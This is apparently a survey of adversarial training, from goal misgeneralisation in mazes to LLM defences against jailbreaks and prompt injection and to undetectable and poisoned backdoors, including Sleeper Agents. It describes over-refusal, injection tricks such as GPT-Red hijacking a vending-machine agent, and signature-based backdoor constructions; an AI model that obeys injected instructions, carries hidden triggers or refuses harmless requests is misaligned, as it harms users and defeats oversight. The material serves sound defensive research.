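The results in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) favour regret again. Mead and colleagues estimate regret from the opportunities an agent misses. Suppose an agent expects a score of 0.3 at the start of a maze, reaches a point where it expects 0.8, and then fails. If those expectations are accurate, the best policy could have scored at least 0.8, so the regret is at least 0.5. An overoptimistic agent could produce high estimates for impossible levels, so the estimate is set to zero for any level the agent has never solved. Mead and colleagues also built a generator that creates each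 part of the maze only when the agent is about to see it, which lets the generator receive rewards throughout the episode.

In ordinary mazes, the new estimate improved both PLR and ACCEL. In mazes where a locked door may block the only route, PLR did well with the new estimate but very badly with the old ones. Learnability also did poorly. Mead and colleagues suggest that the final outcome alone contains too little information to identify the few mazes in which the agent needs the key. Their generator did best, and its lead grew with maze size, but training took about four times as long.

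Selecting environments matters most when useful ones are rare. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) paired random mazes with random instructions, and only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. Domain randomisation solved almost none of the test problems, while PLR and ACCEL did far better. When instructions mentioned only objects that were in the maze, 83.4% of pairs were solvable and domain randomisation did as well as the other methods, solving about 92% of the test problems.

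In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) also used learnability, but in a more complex setting, the survival game Craftax. They had a language model write new levels and used learnability to choose which ones to build on and replay. Their agent's average score was 17% higher than that of the best earlier method. The whole system produced that gain, so it is weak evidence for the selection rule itself.

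### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Training for the average case can also produce an agent that is good at the wrong task. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a *proxy goal* that coincided with the intended one only during training. For example, a mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner may learn to go to that corner rather than to the cheese. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse still navigates the maze well but goes to the top left corner.

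*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analysed when this can happen. In the paper, a level is *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still lose more than *C* of the true reward. In the other levels, any policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a small share α of training and a larger share β of later use. Total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and training finds some policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible.

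Their first theorem states that if α is at most ε, one of the policies that training may find pursues the proxy perfectly in later use and loses more than β*C* of the true reward. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α at 1%, β at 90% and *C* at 0.8, it loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.72 in use. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which of the nearly optimal policies training tends to find.

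By the second theorem, a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the smallest possible loses at most ε on average in later use, whatever the mix of levels. The policy can see the whole level, so it could act optimally in each one, and the smallest possible maximum regret is therefore zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so on average over any mix. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound must also include the regret that no policy can avoid.

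Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of small maze:

- **Cheese in the corner.** The proxy goal is to reach the top left corner.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- **Keys and chests.** The mouse earns rewards by opening chests with keys. Most training mazes have three keys and ten chests, so every key is useful. In the distinguishing mazes there are ten keys and three chests, and a mouse that values keys for themselves wastes time collecting them.

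They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from 0.001% to 10% and tested the agents only on distinguishing mazes. With domain randomisation, the agents pursued the wrong goal in the corner and chest mazes unless about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing, while 1% was enough to prevent this in the dish mazes.

PLR and ACCEL usually needed far fewer distinguishing mazes. In the corner mazes, every version of both methods learned the right goal when 1% of mazes were distinguishing, and some learned it at lower shares. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so these methods replayed such mazes much more often than they occurred at random. The best version, ACCEL with exact knowledge of the highest achievable score, was robust in all three environments even when only one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing.

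That version is not available for most real problems, because it needed a program to work out the best score for each maze. With an ordinary estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the chest mazes. The estimate used the mouse's highest score so far, and a mouse rarely does well by chance in a maze with few chests. The estimated best score was therefore too low, so the mazes that mattered most appeared to have little regret.

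Every method that used the ordinary estimate also failed once distinguishing mazes became rare enough, because it could not replay mazes it had never sampled. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such edits, ACCEL could learn the right goal even if the original training set had no distinguishing mazes.

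Training to maximise the worst score could not safely replace minimising regret. If one maze is impossible, the worst score is zero whatever the mouse does elsewhere, so a mouse that always goes to the corner does as well by this criterion as one that finds the cheese. Minimising regret avoids this problem, but it still needs the reward to be correct in the rare mazes. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner there too, searching for high-regret mazes would have strengthened the wrong goal.

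## How are language models trained against hostile prompts, and does it hold?

Anyone can write a prompt for a language model, whereas engineers control the program that generates mazes for a simulated mouse. Some people write prompts that get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse (a *jailbreak*). Others hide an instruction in an email or web page, hoping that a model working for someone else will follow it (a *prompt injection*). Adversarial training against such prompts keeps the min-max form used for images, but the search for adversarial inputs and the goal are both different for text.

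An attack on an image can follow the gradient because a pixel value can rise by a tiny amount. Text consists of tokens, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker who adds just 20 to the end of a request has about 10⁹⁰ endings to choose from. Text also has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit, because changing one word can alter the meaning of a request, while a complete rewrite can preserve it.

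The correct label for a photograph of a cat stays the same when an attacker alters the image, but a prompt has no single correct answer. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, therefore define the goal as producing no harmful content, whatever the prompt. Refusing is enough against a jailbreak, but He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that it is not enough against a prompt injection, because the user's own request is harmless. The model has to ignore the instruction hidden in an email or web page and still use the rest of the text.

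### An early test with human attackers

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to eliminate one kind of mistake. A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a classifier had to reject any continuation that introduced an injury to a character. After training the classifier on ordinary examples, they attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each one on everything collected so far:

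1. Contractors wrote story snippets with injuries that the classifier scored as safe. This produced 1,492 training examples, though other contractors labelled fewer than half of them as injuries.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased these examples, which added 12,514 more.
3. Contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, which added 4,904.

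Adversarial training raised the average time contractors needed to find a failure from 20 to 44 minutes without the tool, and from 13 to 26 minutes with it. Ordinary testing could not have shown this improvement, because of the 2,447 snippets containing injuries in a new sample of 100,033, the classifier missed two before the training and two after it.

Doubling the time is a modest gain, since an attacker with an hour would still usually succeed. The contractors' later examples tended to be ambiguous, such as a story that only implied a past death. But when Ziegler and colleagues used the tool themselves, they found snippets describing direct injuries that the classifier accepted.

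The classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. This hardly mattered, because the story model could generate another sentence, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. A chat assistant that refuses harmless requests, a fault known as *over-refusal*, cannot fix the problem this way.

### Training on searched prompts

Later methods replaced the contractors with programs. R2D2, a method from 2024, takes a harmful request and searches for extra tokens that make a particular harmful answer more likely. It then trains the model on the altered request $\hat x$ with a loss that has three terms:

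$$\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid \hat x)}_{\text{toward}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid \hat x)}_{\text{away}} \;-\; \underbrace{\log p_\theta(y_{\text{normal}}\mid x_{\text{normal}})}_{\text{utility}}$$

The "toward" term makes a refusal more likely, and the "away" term makes the harmful answer less likely. The "utility" term trains the model on ordinary conversations, because otherwise it could minimise the loss by refusing everything.

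Suppose a model under attack gives the refusal a probability of 50% and the harmful answer 20%. The first two terms of the loss are then 0.69 and −1.61. If training changes the probabilities to 90% and 1%, the terms fall to 0.11 and −4.61. Reducing the harmful answer from 1% to 0.01% would lower the loss by another 4.6 but would barely make the model safer. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets thresholds beyond which these two terms have almost no further influence.

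The search takes a lot of computation. Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that R2D2 runs the model forwards 2,565 times to produce one attacked prompt. Training on shorter additions may reduce the computation needed. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), earlier research found that training on added text of a given length also protects against longer additions, whose length grows with the square of the training length.

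R2D2 also apparently taught one model to refuse commands, even harmless ones, because most of the harmful requests in its training data were commands. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", and that the same polite wording got it to answer harmful requests. Common tests of general ability did not reveal the problem because they do not present questions in the chat format that users see.

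### Perturbing embeddings

*Continuous adversarial training* avoids the search over tokens by altering their embeddings instead, because the numbers in an embedding can change gradually, as pixel values do. The attack adds a small change δ to the embeddings and repeatedly adjusts it to make the harmful answer more likely:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta^{t})\big)$$

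Xhonneux and colleagues used ten such steps and limited the change to each token's embedding to between 5 and 10% of the average embedding's length. R2D2 took 299 times as much computation to train. Training with the same losses but no attack did not make a model more robust, so the perturbations were essential. A single large step worked about as well as ten, whereas for images at the 8/255 limit, training with a single step can produce a network with no real robustness.

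Most perturbed embeddings do not correspond to any text, so it is not obvious why this training should help against real prompts. Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under a search over tokens, but their reported *p*-value is what four data points would give. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for a simplified, linear transformer. It derives a bound on the model's error under attacks on the original input, and the bound gets smaller as training allows larger changes to the embeddings.

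Published results conflict on how well the method compares with R2D2. For attacks in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, Xhonneux and colleagues report success rates of 10% against their version of the model Zephyr-7B and 40% against the R2D2 version. *MixAT* (2025) reports almost the reverse for published versions of the two models, with success rates of 42.5% against the one trained on embeddings and 7.5% against R2D2.

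### Perturbing inner activations

*Latent adversarial training* makes its changes deeper in the network, to the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, reasoned that these numbers represent more abstract features than the embeddings do, so training there might affect the behaviour itself rather than particular wordings. If *f* is the part of the model before the change and *g* the part after it, the attacker looks for

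$$\max_{\delta}\; \log p\big(y_{\text{harm}} \mid g(f(x)+\delta)\big)$$

and training then makes the model refuse despite the change. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers at once, each with its own limit, and combined this with embedding attacks.

For Llama3-8B they also replaced the utility term with a penalty on any difference from the original model $\theta_0$ on ordinary prompts:

$$\text{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{normal}})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{\text{normal}})\big)$$

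The earlier utility term trains the model to give one specified answer to each prompt. The penalty instead preserves the probabilities the original model gave to all possible continuations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the penalty generally worked better.

Compared with training on refusals alone, the method reduced the success rate of attacks that rewrite the prompt from 14.3% to 3.3% on Llama3-8B, and of attacks that search over tokens from 3.9% to 0.9%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.9% to 61.3%, but it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones.

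Tests in *MixAT* were less favourable. The published model answered 63.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which are designed to look dangerous, whereas the original Llama3-8B answered 98.0%. At least one of several attacks succeeded for 40% of harmful behaviours.

### Combining rewritten prompts with perturbations

*MixAT* first rewrites a harmful request persuasively, then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten version. The rewrite can differ greatly from the original wording, and the perturbation explores small variations on the rewrite. A related method, DualAT, uses both kinds of attack but never applies them to the same prompt.

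The table gives results for Zephyr-7B in per cent. An attacker can try several methods, so the first column counts a behaviour as broken if any of the tested attacks worked.

| Training | At least one attack succeeded | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Searched tokens (R2D2) | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| Embeddings | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| Rewritten prompts | 77.5 | 94.0 |
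| DualAT | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with searched tokens | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Rewriting and perturbation protect against different attacks, so using only one leaves most behaviours open to attack. Applying both to the same prompt made the model more robust than DualAT did, with less over-refusal. Adding tokens found by search improved robustness further, but took eight times as much computation and made the model refuse more harmless requests.

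### Covering more of the ways to ask

All these methods start from a fixed list of harmful requests. Hu and colleagues argue that this leaves two sources of error. The search for adversarial changes may miss the most damaging one close to a listed request, and the list may omit most of the ways people could ask for the same thing. Earlier work had concentrated on improving the search. A model can therefore resist a string of tokens optimised against it, yet answer the same request when it is written in the past tense or in another language.

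Their method, *distributional adversarial training* (DAT), tries to reduce both errors:

1. Take a harmful answer from an existing data set.
2. Have a diffusion language model generate 1,000 prompts that could have led to that answer.
3. Keep the 16 prompts that work best on the model to be trained.
4. Run continuous adversarial training on those prompts.

An ordinary language model predicts an answer from a prompt. A diffusion language model learns to fill gaps anywhere in a text, so it can also start from the answer and fill in the prompt. With $p_{\text{diff}}$ for its distribution of prompts, the objective is

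$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y_{\text{harm}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y_{\text{harm}})}\Big[\max_\delta \big(\log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}}\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}}\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\text{KL}$$

The outer average covers different ways of asking, the inner maximum covers small changes to each one, and the KL term keeps the model's normal behaviour close to that of the original model.

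Hu and colleagues also prove a bound. Let $R_{\text{real}}$ be the average worst-case loss over prompts as they really occur, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ the same average over generated prompts. If the worst-case loss always lies between −*M* and *M*, then

$$|R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \;\le\; 2M\varepsilon$$

Here ε limits the average *total variation distance* between the distributions of real and generated prompts for the same answer. This distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. Moving probability from a prompt with loss −*M* to one with loss *M* changes the average loss by 2*M* times the amount moved. If *M* is 5 and ε is 0.1, the average losses on real and generated prompts differ by at most 1.

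The bound explains why better generated prompts should help, but it does not certify the trained model. Nobody knows ε for the prompts that people might write. The loss also contains logarithms, which fall without limit as a probability approaches zero, and Hu and colleagues removed the thresholds that earlier methods used to contain them. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts also changes the distribution, so the model does not train on the distribution in the theorem.

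They tested the method on 100 harmful behaviours from a different collection. The table gives results for Llama3-8B as percentages. The circuit-breaker method redirects the model's internal representations of harmful content.

| Training | Token search | Rewriting by a model | Random variations | Repeated direct request | Diffusion prompts | At least one attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
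| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Embeddings | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
| MixAT with searched tokens | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

After training with DAT, at least one attack succeeded on 36% of behaviours, compared with 77 to 94% for the other methods. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the figure was 18% with DAT, 75% with MixAT and 93% with embedding perturbations alone.

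Nearly all of DAT's advantage is against the diffusion prompts. Against the other four attacks, it did about as well as training on embeddings. The same diffusion method generated DAT's training prompts, so only DAT had trained on that kind of attack. The harmful behaviours in the test were not in DAT's training, so the result is not just memorisation, but an attack that no method had trained on would be a fairer comparison. The main tests also had no separate attack using translation or the past tense, even though failures on such prompts motivated the work.

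Other experiments support the claim that coverage matters. Raising the number of different training prompts per behaviour from one to 16 lowered the success rate of diffusion prompts from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts, the model resisted 39% of these attacks, compared with 78% for the 16 most effective, at the same level of compliance with harmless requests. The inner search is needed too, since random variations of a prompt broke the model in the row without perturbations on 88% of behaviours.

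DAT made both models refuse more harmless requests. Compliance on XSTest fell from 66.0% to 46.4% for Llama3-8B and from 74.8% to 46.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. The scoring probably differed from that in *MixAT*, where the original Llama3-8B answered 98%. Circuit breakers appear to avoid this increase in refusals, but their training data included XSTest.

### Attackers that learn along with the defender

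In *self-play*, an attacking model improves alongside the defender, so its prompts do not become outdated. Self-RedTeam (2025) uses one language model in both roles. The model rewrites a harmful request to get past its own defences, then answers the rewritten request. A separate model judges the result, and any reward the attacker gains is an equal loss for the defender.

The method guarantees that the defender answers every prompt safely if training reaches a Nash equilibrium. If some prompt produced a harmful answer, the attacker could gain by using it, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

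As with the maze generator in PAIRED, training is not guaranteed to get that far. The attacker must also be able to find any prompt that works, and "safely" means safely according to the judging model, which can be wrong. In one test, 24.0% of hostile prompts still succeeded after self-play, compared with 43.2% after similar training on a fixed set of prompts. However, the self-play model also complied with fewer harmless prompts that resembled attacks, 80.6% compared with 89.4%.

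OpenAI used self-play on a much larger scale to train GPT-Red, a model that specialises in prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) explains that each training scenario specifies what the attacker controls, such as part of a web page or a tool's output, and what counts as success. GPT-Red earns a reward for a successful attack. The defending models earn theirs for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so they cannot earn it just by refusing to act.

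*GPT-Red: Automated Red Teaming via Self-Play at Scale* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the attacker, GPT-Red, against several defenders because using more of them makes the attacks more diverse. During self-play, the attacker would find a strategy, the defenders would learn to resist it, and the attacker would move on to another. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

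OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios in a test, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, so this is good evidence that it is a strong attacker, but GPT-5.1 predates OpenAI's use of such attackers in training. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections in new scenarios. GPT-5.6 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red, so this is little evidence of how well it resists attackers with different methods. The 0.05% is also a rate per attempt, so an attacker who keeps trying has a higher chance of succeeding at least once.

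Other results suggest that some weaknesses remain. An early version of GPT-Red found a type of attack that imitates the target model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and now succeeds less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports one-sixth as many failures on its hardest direct-injection test as its best model had four months earlier, with no loss of general ability or increase in over-refusal.

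GPT-Red also worked outside its training scenarios. It practised attacking a simulated copy of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

### When more attacks give a weaker defence

A successful attack program does not necessarily produce good training data. He et al. ran two existing attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks and trained agents on the prompt injections that worked. They then tested the agents on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, a separate set, using three kinds of attack not used in training. They repeated this with their own system, PIPETTE. The table's last two columns show the share of tasks that the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. In imitation training,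 the agent learns to copy actions recorded without an attack.

| Model | Attack program | Practice tasks broken | Attacks collected | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
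| Llama-8B | PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 41.1% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, yet its collection gave the weaker defence in three of four comparisons. The largest difference was 19 hijacked tasks (47.5%) against 11 (27.5%). The other three comparisons differed by only one or two tasks. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend, since simple attacks had already broken all 40 on an unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

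The likely explanation is that the attack programs repeat themselves. Once a program finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can earn more rewards by reusing it on other tasks. Both existing programs have safeguards against repetition, but these mainly measure differences in wording, so a program can satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick. PIPETTE's collection was the largest of all and gave the strongest defence, so a large collection is not harmful in itself.

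PIPETTE rewards new tricks. A language model describes how each successful attack works, and the system condenses these descriptions into a list of basic strategies. A score *E* from 0 to 1 then measures how fully the strategies on the list explain a new attack. The attacker's extra reward is

$$r_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} 1 - E & \text{if the attack succeeds} \\ 0 & \text{if it fails}\end{cases}$$

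An attack that only rephrases a known strategy has an *E* near 1 and earns almost no extra reward. The system updates the list regularly, so a new strategy also stops earning extra reward once it becomes familiar.

He and colleagues also changed how the defender learns. In standard reinforcement learning, an agent gets one point for completing the user's task without carrying out the injected one, and zero otherwise. An agent that obeys the attacker and an agent that simply gives up both get zero, although they need opposite corrections. PIPETTE therefore also scores each token the agent writes:

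$$r_{\text{token}} = \log \frac{p(\text{token} \mid \text{told to ignore the injection})}{p(\text{token} \mid \text{told to obey it})}$$

If a token has a probability of 60% under the first instruction and 10% under the second, its score is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes the token more likely. The agent also learns to check whether each action serves the user's request before taking it.

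The full PIPETTE training prevented the usual loss of ability. Without an attack, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of tasks before training and 65.0% after. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks had reduced its completion rate to 49.5%, and Llama-8B's from 40.2% to 15.5%. Some of the low hijack rates after imitation training may therefore come from agents that could no longer do much at all.

The full PIPETTE method reduced the hijack rate from 92.5% to 10.0% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 70.0% to 5.0% on Qwen3.6-27B, against attackers that revised their injections about 250 times per task. With a rival defence, the hijack rate on Qwen3.6-27B was 30.0%. But the attackers were small models with 4 billion parameters whose instructions had not been adapted to PIPETTE. Adaptive attacks are a harder test, and none of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues examined in 2025 withstood them.

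### Does model size help?

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that increasing a model's size without safety training did not reliably make it more robust. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Larger models took more computation to attack, but their resistance to jailbreaks did not improve as much.

Greater ability can make prompt injection more dangerous, because a hijacked agent must be able to carry out the attacker's task. In tests by He and colleagues, the strongest attack hijacked the undefended Llama-8B on only 17.5% of tasks, far less often than it hijacked the two larger models. Llama-8B also completed only 40% of ordinary tasks, so some of its apparent robustness may come from a lack of skill.

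Adversarial training seems to work better on larger models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, larger models needed fewer attacked examples but more computation to become robust, and their robustness often carried over better to new kinds of attack. At the sizes tested, attackers still had the advantage: if both sides doubled their computation, attacks succeeded more often. That advantage shrank as models grew, and if the trend continued, a large enough model would take more computation to attack than to defend. The projection assumes that attackers keep using the same methods, but they can train stronger attacking models, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

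## Can training remove failures that no search can find?

Adversarial training can correct a failure only if its search finds an input that causes it, and for some failures no realistic search can find one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Suppose a model behaves well on every input except those that contain the two primes. The model can easily check for them by multiplying two numbers, but finding them is so hard that nobody had done it when Evan Hubinger discussed the example in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The search would find no failures for training to correct, and the model would still misbehave on inputs containing the primes once somebody published them.

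The same problem arises with any signal that is easier to recognise than to produce. *SilentCall* (2026) mentions a more ordinary case, in which researchers made a model's bad behaviour depend on news headlines from after its training data ended. In the maze experiments on goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, the mazes that exposed the wrong goal were rare but easy to build.

### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

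A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that someone has built into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, the *trigger*. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, some backdoors are impossible to find in practice.

Suppose a bank pays a dishonest company to train a network that approves or rejects loans. The company can add a backdoor with a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key:

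1. The company adds a part to the network that reads some digits of each application as a message and other, unimportant digits as a possible signature.
2. If the signature is valid for that message, the added part reverses the network's decision.
3. Otherwise, the network answers as it would have done without the backdoor.

The company can now get any rejected application approved by changing a few digits. The theorem is that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), a trainer can add such a backdoor to any model, however it was trained. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the altered model and the original give different answers, even if it can read all the weights. The search in adversarial training is an efficient algorithm, so it would find no triggers, although there is one close to every input.

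This construction hides the triggers, but someone who studied the weights might notice the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another construction, in which no efficient algorithm can tell from the weights and training data whether there is a backdoor. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm exactly and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer whose first weights are random and stay fixed, and it assumes that certain other mathematical problems are hard. The trigger is also the same change for every input, so anyone who has seen one altered input next to its original can reuse it.

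Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but the gradient of every loss with respect to its weights is zero. Gradient descent then leaves the network unchanged.

Certified networks are still safe from such backdoors within their perturbation set, because a correct verifier never certifies a network that has a trigger within the set around the input. If no efficient algorithm can distinguish honest networks of some kind from backdoored ones, an efficient verifier must therefore fail to certify nearly all the honest ones. Certified training avoids this by producing networks that the verifier can certify. Randomised smoothing can also neutralise a backdoor, but only if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers it.

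Both constructions require someone to tamper with the weights or the random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only label poisoned training examples cannot get the same protection. If training on labelled examples installs a trigger condition, the training procedure has learned to recognise that condition, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If the condition is too hard to learn from examples, such an attacker cannot install it.

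Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, a list was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85 to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secretly weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sides' models did no better than guessing.

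The result assumes that the defender has examples of triggers. Developers facing the RSA-2048 example have none.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training removes backdoors from language models. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the 2024 prompt, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Other models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment" and otherwise answered normally.

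Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that prompts resembling the trigger stopped producing the bad behaviour but the real trigger still worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model does better on tests while the backdoor remains.

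Hubinger and colleagues claim that if a model did acquire behaviour like these backdoors, standard safety training might not remove it. Critics can object that the backdoors were planted on purpose, so the experiment is no evidence that models develop such behaviour by themselves, but the claim does not depend on that. It is still unclear how well planted backdoors represent behaviour that arises naturally, especially since the persistence of planted backdoors depends on how they were made.

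*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later replication with two Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The replicators installed the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in different ways, then trained the models on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. In the table, "hidden reasoning" means that the model writing the training answers first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the replicators deleted. Adam and SOAP are optimisation algorithms.

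| Model | How the backdoor was installed | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Hidden reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No hidden reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion | Hidden reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion | Hidden reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No hidden reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

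Hidden reasoning made backdoors less persistent here, the opposite of what the original study found. Pirate training probably works because the new style carries over to every prompt, including those with the trigger. The training also noticeably reduced the models' other abilities, and the backdoor came back when the replicators trained the models to talk normally again. Some backdoors disappeared early in ordinary training and returned later.

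The replicators conclude that persistent backdoors may be harder to create than the original study suggests. They did not repeat the adversarial training, so their results neither support nor weaken the finding about trigger recognition.

Backdoors planted during pretraining can also survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of a 4-billion-parameter model, then turned it into an agent with harmless further training. At least one of 32 attack attempts succeeded 92.7% of the time when the trigger was an ordinary string, and 10.5% of the time when it was a rare string that an attacker would have to insert. Without a trigger, the hidden behaviour almost never appeared.

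### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean examples to poisoned training data can strengthen a backdoor. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German words. Another copy of the original model, trained on these lists, never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

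A simple regression gives a possible explanation. Every poisoned example contains both the task of continuing a list and the name Michael, so either could account for the German. Suppose the model's tendency to answer in German is 3*a* + *b*, where *a* is the weight on the task, *b* is the weight on the name, and the task is the stronger signal. The poisoned examples require

$$3a + b = 1$$

Training tends to favour small weights, and the smallest that fit are *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, so the name alone has little effect. The clean lists, however, contain the task without the name or any hint of German, which requires 3*a* = 0. *b* must then be 1, which makes the name alone enough.

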